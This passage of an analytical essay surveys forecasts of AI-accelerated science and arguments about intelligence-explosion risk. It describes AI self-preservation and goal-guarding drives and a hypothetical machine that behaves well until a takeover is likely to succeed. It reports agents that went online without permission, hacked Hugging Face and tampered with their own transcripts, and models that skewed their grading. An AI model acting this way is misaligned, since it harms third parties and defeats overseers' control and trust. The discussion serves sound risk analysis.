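Amodei imagines a virtual biologist that designs experiments, tells people or robots how to run them and invents new methods. He thinks more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He guesses that AI could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold, because the same few people keep making them, many began as small projects, and some came years later than they could have. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but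 took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Many of these discoveries also don't depend on one another, so copies of the AI could pursue them at the same time.

This is weak evidence that good ideas are scarce in biology. Successful scientists also get the best laboratories and students, which would make the same names recur. In hindsight, it is easy to notice the neglected idea that worked and forget the many that didn't.

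Amodei is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but he doubts that anyone could get a century's worth in one year, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments depend on the results of others. He is less worried about clinical trials, many of which are slow because the drug barely works and only a huge study can detect a small benefit. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that helps ten times as much needs about a hundredth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months.

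These are his guesses for the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives:

| Target | Forecast | Amodei's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all of it | Twentieth-century progress, and mRNA vaccines |
| Cancer | Deaths and new cases down by 95% or more | Death rates already falling about 2% a year, and treatments fitted to each cancer's genome |
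| Genetic disease | Prevention of most of it, and perhaps cures for most existing cases | Embryo screening and safer descendants of CRISPR |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, though existing damage may remain | Better measurement would show what causes it |
| Mental illness | Cures for most of it | New drugs, control of neural circuits and better behavioural treatment |
| Lifespan | About 150 years | Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century |

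Amodei admits that he used no rigorous method, and the trends he cites don't quite support two of the entries. If cancer death rates keep falling by 2% a year, they will be 64% lower after fifty years and 87% lower after a hundred. A 95% fall would take about 148 years.

The lifespan forecast is weaker. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the twentieth century, and Amodei forecasts another doubling, to 150. But as he acknowledges, the earlier rise came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood. Preventing such deaths can raise the average by decades without anyone reaching an unusual age, but an average of 150 would require slowing ageing itself. His better evidence is that some drugs increase the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50% and that some turtles live for 200 years. Nobody could confirm the forecast within the decade, because people would first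 have to live that long.

### A century of progress in ten years

William MacAskill, a philosopher, and Fin Moorhouse make a similar forecast for technology as a whole. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would contribute as much. Two trends make it grow. AI companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power for running models each year, and a model of a given ability becomes about ten times cheaper to run. The number of AI researchers that companies could run therefore grows each year by a factor of

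$$2.5 \times 10 = 25$$

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

This makes little difference while the AI contribution is small. But suppose it comes to equal the human contribution, and call each of them 1. If the trends continue, total research effort after $t$ years is

$$1.04^t + 25^t$$

Total research effort rises from 2 to about 26 after one year and about 626 after two. It would grow fiftyfold in about 17 months, compared with about a century at 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

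They think 25 may be too low, because developers could use the same computing power to run fewer but more capable researchers. Improvements that developers make after a model's main training might also raise the factor to 75. But they expect the trends to slow. They estimate that the largest training runs can grow another 10,000-fold before reaching limits such as electrical power, and that better algorithms might add a factor of 1,000. Together that is ten millionfold over a decade, or about fivefold a year, compared with at least tenfold a year recently.

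The tenfold fall in running costs is the most doubtful figure. MacAskill and Moorhouse base it on the price of matching GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, on a broad test of knowledge, which fell about 500-fold in less than three years. They also cite a rough rule that doubling the effective computing power used in training halves the cost of running a model at a given level of ability. But answering test questions more cheaply is different from doing research more cheaply, and GPT-3.5 could not replace a researcher. The calculation applies only once AI systems can do a researcher's whole job.

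In a 2012 reply to McDermott, Chalmers argued that speed and numbers alone might produce something very close to AI++, even if no algorithm could be much better than those the human brain uses. He imagined a being that did in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. That being would have to work about 160 million times as fast as the whole project, far faster than Amodei assumes.

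MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in fields such as mathematics and computer science, where researchers can get far by reasoning and simulation. They expect smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, such as in drug development, which much of Amodei's list depends on. The two views are compatible, because Amodei's tenfold speed-up is modest compared with a research effort that grows 25-fold every year. But MacAskill and Moorhouse's view suggests that new medicines may arrive later than other benefits.

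### Poverty

Machines could end poverty by making goods very cheap. If they design the products, run the factories and build more machines, the supply of human workers stops limiting output, and prices could fall towards the cost of materials and energy. In 1959, Good expected that people would no longer need to work. In 1962, he added simple robots that would take orders from people and have their "brains" in the main machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe enough material abundance for everyone to have a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy.

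Amodei is less confident about economic growth in poor countries than about medicine, because corruption and weak institutions keep countries poor and new inventions don't remove them. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in developing countries. Better economic decisions would contribute 10 points, about the rate at which several East Asian economies grew in the late twentieth century, and the spread of new technology would contribute the other 10. He thinks this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years. On his figures, income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States. If the population stayed the same size, 20% growth would raise the African figure to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, or about a sixth of the current American level.

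He is more hopeful about spreading better health. He guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, partly because some of them need little organisation. A single-dose malaria vaccine, for example, is easier to deliver than a treatment patients need every time they catch the disease. Health workers could also release mosquitoes with a bacterium that stops them carrying a disease, and these mosquitoes would pass the bacterium to others without further help.

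Even if goods were abundant, people would still have to decide how to distribute them. Good listed unemployment among the problems the machines would create. Amodei expects human work to stay valuable for a while, but he thinks AI will eventually become so capable and cheap that the present economic system no longer makes sense. He suspects a universal basic income would be only a small part of the answer.

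### Government and peace

I. J. Good thought the machines could make useful political and economic suggestions, and would need to, because ending disease would cause overpopulation and robots would put people out of work. He wanted there eventually to be a single machine, under United Nations control. If America and Russia built the first two, he supposed the machines would meet and decide to merge, perhaps leading to world government. He did not address the hard part of getting two rival governments to allow this.

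More recent proposals are more modest. Some conflicts continue because each side misjudges the other, or because neither can find a deal that both would accept. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to build AI tools that help people assess evidence, make deals and take decisions. Amodei suggests that AI could help citizens find common ground and get the public services they are entitled to. He also thinks it could make the law more consistent. Courts rely on vague standards such as "cruel and unusual punishment", which ordinary software cannot apply and judges apply unevenly. An AI system could apply them in the same way each time. (It could also make the same biased judgement each time, so he wants researchers to inspect such systems for hidden bias, and he doesn't propose replacing judges.)

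Peace is a harder problem than disease, because a hostile government can use AI to fight back. Amodei sees no strong reason to think AI will favour peace or democracy, and he expects it to improve propaganda and surveillance. He proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in AI, use it to achieve military superiority, and offer to share the benefits with countries that support the coalition. This plan would work only if the coalition got ahead and then used its power well.

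Faster progress could make governing harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Because people would not think any faster, it would be like living through a century of new technology while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

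For this reason they reject the view that once AI systems share our goals, those systems will solve everything else. Some dangers will come before such systems exist, and some solutions, such as new institutions or agreements to share power, may be possible only if people work on them beforehand.

Amodei has since put more emphasis on the dangers. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he writes that humanity is entering a turbulent and inevitable "rite of passage", and that it is deeply unclear whether our institutions are mature enough for the power that AI will bring. He calls his earlier essay, with its forecasts of cures and growth, the dream of a civilisation that has already dealt with the risks.

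### Puzzles that people may be unable to solve

Some philosophical problems have gone unsolved for so long that they may be beyond the human mind. One is the problem of consciousness, which is to explain why physical processes in a brain come with any experience. Chalmers suggested that even if humans cannot solve it, "our superintelligent descendants may be able to get somewhere with it".

An editor of the book in which Good's 1962 essay appeared added a note suggesting that some problems might take even a very good AI a long time to solve, and that human scientists might have an advantage where the clues come from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. The editor's example was psychical research, but a simpler explanation for that field's lack of progress is that psychic phenomena don't exist. Consciousness is a better example, because a machine without experiences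 might not know what it was supposed to explain.

In *Satori Before Singularity* (satori is the Zen Buddhist term for awakening), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2012) had a different idea of progress, in which a mind stops asking certain metaphysical questions. Any creature that can tell how things seem from how they are can wonder, as Descartes did, whether everything it perceives is an illusion. It then comes to think of itself as an inner self cut off from an outer world, and can't explain how the two fit together. The philosopher Colin McGinn argues that people can't form the concepts needed to explain how the brain produces consciousness. Shanahan thinks that people have the concepts they need, but also an ingrained habit of asking metaphysical questions that no evidence could answer. A *post-reflective* mind would have confronted those questions before giving them up. He finds this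 attitude in Wittgenstein's later work and in parts of Buddhist philosophy.

Shanahan thinks AI could do without a belief in a separate self more easily than people can. Evolution equipped us to protect one body and one life, so we can hardly help believing in such a self. Engineers could build AI systems that regularly split and merge, with enough time in between to complete a train of thought. These systems would conclude from their thinking only that there is thought, rather than Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". The question of which of them had survived a merger would mean little to them. They might also not want to create successors, which would be a motivational defeater and could stop the explosion at AI+.

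Chalmers noticed that Shanahan's superintelligent minds held the views Shanahan found most attractive. By the same reasoning, he joked, AI++ systems "will certainly be dualists", who believe that consciousness is something over and above the physical. More seriously, he expected them to have insights that nobody has anticipated.

The joke is a little unfair, because Shanahan does give a reason why his minds would lose interest in the self. But his reason only explains why they would stop asking the question. A person born without a sense of smell may never wonder why coffee smells as it does, and it can still be a good question. Shanahan also allows that an AI of this general kind might be conscious and able to suffer, and a being with no lasting self could still ask why anything hurts. He later described the paper as a playful extension of his Wittgensteinian view, on a page of his website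 titled *Consciousness and Philosophy of Mind*.

People might not be able to follow a superintelligence's explanation of consciousness. In medicine, a similar lack of understanding would hardly matter, since patients can recover whether or not anyone understands the drug. In mathematics, a separate program can check a proof that is too long for any person to read. A theory of consciousness might allow neither kind of check.

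People can understand some explanations that they could not have found themselves. Many physics students understand relativity, though few could have discovered it. If consciousness is like this, the machine's explanation would solve the puzzle for us as well as for the machine. But if McGinn is right, people could repeat the explanation without understanding it. Shanahan begins his paper with Wittgenstein's remark that we would not understand a lion that could talk, because understanding depends on a shared form of life. We might have even less in common with a superintelligence than with a lion.

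In that case the machine would have solved the problem, but people would still be puzzled. They might learn useful things from it, such as which animals and machines can suffer, and act on them as patients act on a diagnosis, but they would have to take the machine's word. Its record of being right about physics and medicine would be only weak evidence that it is right about consciousness, where people can't check any of its answers. If one superintelligence were a dualist and another agreed with Wittgenstein, people might have no way to tell which was right.

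## How an intelligence explosion could end badly

A system that could invent a cure for every disease could also invent a new disease, and what it did would depend on its goals and on who controlled it. Chalmers expected disaster, by human standards, if a powerful AI+ or AI++ had the wrong values, even if those values weren't malicious.

### The argument from indifference

Suppose that a superintelligence values scientific progress and is neutral about whether humans exist. Chalmers argues that we could not then expect humans to survive in the long run, because what happens in a world with AI++ may depend largely on what the AI++ values. A system might also value human life only as one kind of conscious or intelligent life, and he calls our chances in that case unclear at best. (It might decide that the same land and energy could support better minds.)

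Robin Hanson has argued that it matters more for AI systems to obey the law than to share our values. Chalmers replied that a system much more powerful than us, with very different values, would have little incentive to obey our laws, and that its own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants.

Neutrality explains why a machine would not go out of its way to protect people, but it doesn't explain why the machine would harm them. Most people are neutral about most species of beetle, and most of those species are doing fine. A neutral machine would be dangerous only if its projects conflicted with human life.

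### Why harmless goals could be dangerous

The usual way to fill this gap is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to use the same means. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against change and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. His example is a chess-playing robot, which can't play while it is switched off and so has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

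*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) lists five such means: survival, unchanged goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. The second is perhaps the least obvious. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips will expect fewer paperclips if someone changes that goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change. For software that can copy itself, keeping its goal may matter more than survival, since the remaining copies can still pursue the goal if one is lost.

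Together with Chalmers's point about indifference, this gives the following argument:

1. A superintelligence will have final goals and will be very good at finding ways to achieve them.
2. For almost any such goals, it is more likely to succeed if it continues to exist, keeps the same goals and controls more matter and energy.
3. People use matter and energy that it could use, and they might switch it off or change its goals.
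4. So unless its goals give people enough weight, it has a reason to disempower or kill them.
5. If it tried, it would probably succeed.
6. So people should not expect to survive a superintelligence that is indifferent to them.

Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate decimals of pi. Say that people let it use one data centre, where it can calculate $N$ digits, and that it could calculate a thousand times as many if it seized the world's power stations and chip factories. Let $p$ be the probability that it would succeed, and assume that people would switch it off immediately if it failed. On average, trying to take over then yields $1000pN$ digits. This beats cooperating when

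$$1000\,pN > N, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{1000}$$

The machine keeps calculating in its data centre, and looks safe, until its chance of overpowering people is better than one in a thousand. Then it acts against them, though its goal hasn't changed. It may wait longer if waiting improves its chances. So good behaviour from a weak system is poor evidence of how it would behave if it became powerful.

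A modest goal might not make the machine safe. Bostrom considers a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more and more resources to recheck its count, since each check would make it slightly more certain. But he says this happens only if using the extra resources has no relevant downside. A machine that is already 99.99% certain it has made 32 paperclips has almost nothing to gain from a war with humanity and a lot to lose. A limited goal therefore offers some protection, as long as the machine could lose the war.

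Bostrom also makes exceptions for systems that lack efficient ways to gather and use resources, since gathering more may not be worthwhile, and for systems whose similarly powerful rivals may already have taken what is available. His argument applies best to a single superintelligence with no serious rivals, which a fast enough explosion could produce.

### Useful for many goals, but pursued how far?

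Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help agents achieve many different goals, but denies that this shows they would pursue it, let alone far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe works only if an agent cares so little about such things that it would accept the end of human control to achieve its goals.

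Chalmers's indifferent machine is such an agent by definition. So I think Thorstad's objection doesn't weaken the argument from indifference, but it raises the question of whether anyone would build a machine like that.

Developers have built systems with goals they didn't intend. Thorstad describes one that put a bucket over its head when researchers rewarded it for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. But he points out that these systems were very simple, and he expects systems trained on most of human knowledge to make fewer such mistakes. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

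This is good evidence that the model can identify what people would object to, but much weaker evidence of what a more capable system would do when acting rather than answering a question. The pi machine would also say it had no plans to harm anyone, as long as saying so helped it calculate pi.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends instrumental convergence. He assumes that an agent maximises expected utility, meaning it picks the option with the best average result, judged by its own goals. Because those goals are unknown, he draws them at random, without favouring any outcome. Suppose ten outcomes are possible, and switching the agent off leads to one of them while leaving it on keeps the other nine open. Each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so there is a 90% chance that it prefers to stay on.

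Most choices are harder to rank by power. Control of a bank and control of a power station are both forms of power, but which is greater depends on what you want to do with it. Tarsney proves that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power unless you know something about its goals, and in those cases convergence doesn't help to predict what it will do. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical. According to Tarsney, Gallow accepts that some goals are convergent but doesn't think power is one of them.

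Absolute power is an exception, because an agent that has it can get whatever the other options offered. Tarsney therefore thinks that convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, the sort that people worry an intelligence explosion would create. But the result applies to randomly drawn goals, and developers train systems to be helpful and harmless, so a great deal depends on how well that training works. Tarsney thinks it is unclear how hard alignment will be.

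### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the training will fail. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that if AI companies succeed in making AI smarter than humans at everything, life on Earth will end (summarised in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*). In an ostensible April Fool's post from 2022, Yudkowsky had already called it obvious that humanity would not solve the alignment problem and offered "death with dignity" as a strategy (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

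Their argument begins with how companies make AI. The *Resources for Chapter 2* on the book's website describe modern AI systems as grown, unlike software that programmers write by hand. An automatic process adjusts billions of numbers until the system's output improves. Engineers don't write the system's goals, and they can't simply read them off afterwards. The system ends up with whatever goals produced good results in training, which may differ from what the trainers wanted. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, but people then invented contraception.

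Yudkowsky and Soares then ask how likely such a process is to produce something that cares about what we care about. They accept that a machine could feel joy and wonder if people carefully crafted it to, in a passage of their book quoted in a medical journal's review, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Huntington, 2026). But these qualities "are not maximally useful", so a process that selects for usefulness would not produce them on its own. A superintelligence without them would be indifferent to us and would have all of Bostrom's reasons to take what we need. There would also be no second attempt, because people can't correct a mistake that first appears in a system stronger than humanity.

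*Book Review*, a critical review in the newsletter Changing Lanes, objects that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things. When the reviewer reposted it, he added evidence against his own objection. Anthropic had asked models to grade transcripts. They gave positive grades about 74% of the time when told that a negative grade would get the transcript's author punished, and 3% of the time when told that a positive grade would. The models seem to have been steering towards an outcome that wasn't part of the task, which is at least something like wanting. But the outcome was a kind one, so this is better evidence that AI systems will have unplanned goals than that those goals will be indifferent to people.

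Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book less coherent than its authors' earlier writing. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, she says that the book's scenario makes sense only if there is a radical discontinuity between the first human-level AI and the systems before it. Gradual progress would let developers discover failures in systems too weak to do much damage. An intelligence explosion is one way the discontinuity could arise. Even without an explosion, the pi example shows that lessons from weak systems might not carry over to strong ones.

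80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists other critiques. One, by Joe Carlsmith, asks how human-like an AI's motivations need to be for it to be safe. An AI with very strange tastes could still be safe if it reliably refused to seize power. Another is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu.

I think the charge that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is unfalsifiable is partly right. If a dangerous machine would behave well until it could win, good behaviour can't refute the theory. But if they count bad behaviour in today's systems as evidence for the theory, they must also count good behaviour as evidence against it, even if only slight evidence.

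*I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a more sympathetic review, calls the first two parts of the book the best explanation of the basic case for a general audience. The reviewer was still not persuaded, because the book leaves out counterarguments he considers crucial. That seems fair to me. The book gives good reasons to expect that training will produce some unintended goals, but it also has to show that those goals will be bad enough to kill everyone.

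### Machines that do as they are told

Some of the dangers would exist even if every machine obeyed its owner perfectly. When Chalmers spoke at West Point Military Academy, someone asked whether the US military or another branch of government might try to prevent the creation of AI because of the risks of an explosion. The consensus among cadets and staff was that it would not, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first. By this reasoning, American AI+ would be risky, but much less so from an American point of view than Chinese AI+.

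Officers in Beijing could reason in the same way. Each country might prefer that both went slowly, but would still hurry if it feared the other's AI more than its own. Chalmers thought that military, financial or intellectual competition would tend to push developers to ignore safety constraints, because these can slow a project or make the result less powerful. We can't predict what governments will do from one conversation at an academy, but the reasoning is worrying because it requires no bad intentions or stupidity on either side.

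The worst case Chalmers describes is a "singularity bomb", an AI+ designed mainly to value the destruction of the planet or of a particular population. Its second goal is to create ever more intelligent systems with the same values until one of them succeeds. Unlike a crude nuclear weapon, a crude singularity bomb would work on improving itself. Better alignment methods would not prevent this, because the bomb would be doing what its makers wanted. Very few people would want to build one, so the danger depends mostly on how many people are able to.

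The first group to control a superintelligence might also use it to gain power over everyone else. Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, leak plans or go on strike. If machines can do those jobs, a ruler needs far fewer people to cooperate. The more reliably an AI follows its owner's instructions, the more useful it is for taking over a country.

### The September 2026 paper

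*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) sets out these dangers for policymakers. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark, who work at OpenAI and Anthropic respectively, two of the companies that are automating AI research.

The mechanism has two parts. AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. To estimate the size of this workforce, Chan and colleagues start from the text that models produce, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day. In one set of tests, models used about $5 \times 10^5$ tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, or about one working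 day. This gives

$$\frac{10^{13}}{5 \times 10^{5}} = 2 \times 10^{7}$$

or 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading companies now employ thousands. The figure assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's systems, which could easily be wrong.

AI is already doing much of the work of AI development at Anthropic. The company reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also reports that by August 2026, AI was doing 26% of its research and development with people supervising only at a high level, up from 1% in March. These are the company's own figures, and code is only one part of research.

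Several things could slow the process down. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more. The authors think the limited evidence on how quickly discoveries get harder favours acceleration. On central estimates from three areas of AI research, and with no other bottleneck, full automation would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half. But for two of the three areas, the range of uncertainty includes values at which progress would fade out instead. The authors also say AI has not yet raised productivity enough to start an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

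An intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and other benefits years or decades earlier. Chan and colleagues think it would also increase the risks in three ways. First, new dangers could arrive faster than society can adapt. Defence might keep pace with attack in computer security, where both are mostly digital, but it might not in biology. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

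The second danger is loss of control. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to spot problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system could also build its own goals into its successors. In a reported incident from July 2026, OpenAI told roughly 1,200 agents to complete separate cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked the AI company Hugging Face for private information and tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

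This looks a lot like instrumental convergence. The agents had a dull task and acquired access and information that nobody had given them. It is also a more serious example than the tomatoes or the keys, and it came a month after Thorstad's paper. But these systems were being tested for their hacking ability, and breaking into one company is very far from disempowering humanity.

Third, an explosion could remove the checks on power within and between states, companies and branches of government. These checks work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. A country could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that. People with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade important officials.

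All of these dangers are uncertain. AI might become superhuman in mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time. Even a superintelligence would have to wait for experiments and supply chains. AI could also speed up safety research, and the spread of capable systems to many countries and companies could help preserve a balance of power.

They want governments to require companies to report how much of their AI research is automated, how fast it is progressing and what goes wrong. They think governments should also consider placing independent auditors inside some companies. They call for ways to pace automated research, isolated networks for testing risky systems, and methods for checking that countries keep any agreements they make. They also want governments to prepare emergency plans, better medical defences and safeguards on their own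 use of AI. The paper warns that a badly designed power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except its favourite.

### Why speed makes everything worse

People usually fix a dangerous technology after it has gone wrong. They notice a problem, work out what caused it and change something. Each step takes time, and much of that time goes on meetings, investigations and laws, which are hard to speed up.

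The Hugging Face attack took place on 11–13 July 2026. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and the evaluators METR and Redwood Research published their investigation on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. That is quick for such an investigation. But if AI progress were ten times faster, six weeks would bring more than a year of progress at today's pace, and the report would describe systems that OpenAI had already replaced several times.

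Speed also affects whether good values survive from one generation to the next. Chalmers worried that even if every system tried to pass on its values, something could go wrong in the creation of a successor. In a crisis, for instance, a system might have to build a powerful successor immediately, with no time to get its values right. In the earlier example, reaching AI++ took 49 generations with gains of 10% each. If each generation has a 99% chance of passing on its values intact, and failures are independent, the chance that all 49 succeed is

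$$0.99^{49} \approx 0.61$$

A process that is 99% reliable at each step has about a two-in-five chance of failing at some point in 50 steps. If each generation of AI takes a year, people can test it and correct some of the errors. If each takes a day, machines would have to do the testing.

An arms race becomes more dangerous for a similar reason. A six-month head start matters little when progress is slow, since the country behind can catch up. If the leader's research speeds up tenfold, six months brings five years of progress at the old pace. That makes falling behind more frightening and skipping a month-long safety test more tempting.

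### How likely is a catastrophe?

Joe Carlsmith published one of the most detailed estimates in 2021. He divided the argument into six steps, which Thorstad also uses, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| By 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
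| It is much harder to build aligned ones than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned ones seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This leads to the full disempowerment of humanity | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for each step gives about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. Separating the steps shows where people disagree. Someone who thinks alignment is twice as likely to be very hard, but otherwise agrees with him, gets 10%. Someone who assigns 90% to every step gets 53%.

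The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next century at one in ten in his book *The Precipice* (2020). Hinton said in 2024 that there was a 10–20% chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years. AI researchers surveyed by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2023 gave a median of 5% for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median of 3% for human extinction from AI by 2100. Superforecasters, who have good records on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. Months of exchanging arguments did little to narrow the gap between the two groups.

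These numbers are opinions, and there is no record of past intelligence explosions to check them against. People who predict elections well may not predict this well. The questions also differ, since some are about extinction and others include a permanent loss of control. Wording affects the answers too. When Grace's team asked other researchers specifically about extinction or disempowerment *caused by a failure to control AI*, the median was 10%, twice the figure for AI causing it in any way. An outcome can't be less likely than one of the ways it could happen, so at least some of these answers can't be careful estimates.

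The numbers show that many people who know the subject well think the risk is far from negligible, but that most of them are much less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that it is hard to be more than 90% confident that everything will go right, which leaves at least a 10% chance that a race to superintelligence ends in ruin. MacAskill answered, correctly, that the book does not argue for a 10% chance of ruin. Its title is justified only if ruin is close to certain, whereas several uncertain steps, such as Carlsmith's, can give a 10% chance if each is fairly likely.

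## Whether self-improvement would speed up or fade out

An intelligence explosion requires that each generation of AI can build a better one, and that the improvements stay large enough and come quickly enough to add up to something far beyond human intelligence. Doubters think the improvements would shrink from one generation to the next.

Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its makers, the next is 5% more intelligent than the first, the one after that gains 2.5%, and so on. However many generations follow, intelligence never gets past

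$$1.1 \times 1.05 \times 1.025 \times \dots \approx 1.21$$

times its starting level. Every machine in this series builds a better machine, just as Good said it could, and the result is about 21% more intelligent than people.

Halving is a steep decline, though. If the first gain is 10%, the outcome depends on how fast the later gains shrink:

| Each gain as a share of the one before | Where intelligence levels off |
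|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 times its start |
| 90% | 2.7 times |
| 97% | 26 times |
| 98% | 130 times |
| 100% | Never |

In the earlier example, AI++ required a hundred times human intelligence. That level is out of reach if each gain is 97% of the last, but reachable at 98%, although it takes 144 generations instead of 49. Whether diminishing returns prevent superintelligence could therefore depend on a difference too small for anyone to measure in advance.

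Growth without a ceiling isn't enough for an explosion either. If each generation's gain is 10% divided by the generation's number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence grows without limit, but a hundredfold rise takes more than $10^{19}$ generations.

According to Chalmers, McDermott (2012) argued in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers* that a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the one before, will reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definition rules out such a series because it sets a minimum size for each step. But the definition doesn't show that anyone could build the next machine, and Chalmers agrees that this is open to question.

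His positive reasons are less formal. More intelligent systems would keep finding new methods, so the process would not depend on squeezing more out of one method. They could also do what he calls "hill-leaping", spotting a promising design far from the current one and going straight to it instead of making a series of small improvements. He would also find it extremely surprising if evolution had come close to the limits of what computation can do. This is a good reason to think that systems much more intelligent than us are possible, but it doesn't tell us how hard they would be to reach.

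The parody about a "teaching explosion" describes a case where improvement is too hard. Chalmers doubts that any simple extension of ordinary training could produce even the first superteacher, so the process might fail before diminishing returns set in.

Robin Hanson bases his claim that ordinary growth would produce superintelligence anyway on more than IQ scores. According to Chalmers, Hanson also observes that over the last 100,000 years human communities have made a gain comparable to the one from mouse to human, and he expects faster modern growth to repeat it within centuries. Repeating it in three centuries would be more than a three-hundredfold speed-up, and Chalmers complains that Hanson gives no argument for it. But Hanson is right that the abilities of a whole community matter as well as those of its cleverest member. Current models of an intelligence explosion mostly describe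 the output of a large community of machine researchers.

### Thorstad's five arguments

Thorstad (2022) makes the fullest sceptical case in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he denies that their intelligence would then grow as fast, and for as long, as an explosion requires.

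He first argues that claims of extremely rapid growth need very strong evidence, and that rapid growth often stops. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18. In 1960, researchers fitted a similar curve to world population and found that the population would become infinite in 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

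This is a fair warning about fitting curves, but Chalmers's argument requires much less than Bostrom's model. Thorstad says that exponential growth is often too slow for an explosion, giving the example of a quantity that doubles every two years and so takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. At that rate, a hundredfold rise takes a little over 13 years, well within the decades that Chalmers allows.

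The second argument is that good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Similarly, the chip industry kept up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of its research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad adds that using machines as researchers wouldn't help, because the difficulty is in the problem itself.

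He is right that machines wouldn't make the remaining ideas easier. But his chip example doesn't support his conclusion very well. Maintaining steady progress while productivity falls eighteenfold takes about eighteen times the effort, or roughly four doublings. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, or around five times for each doubling of effort. If the number of researchers had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, the workforce would have grown far faster than the problem got harder. An intelligence explosion would create this situation, with better AI taking the place of more transistors. The question is then whether the workforce or the difficulty of research grows faster.

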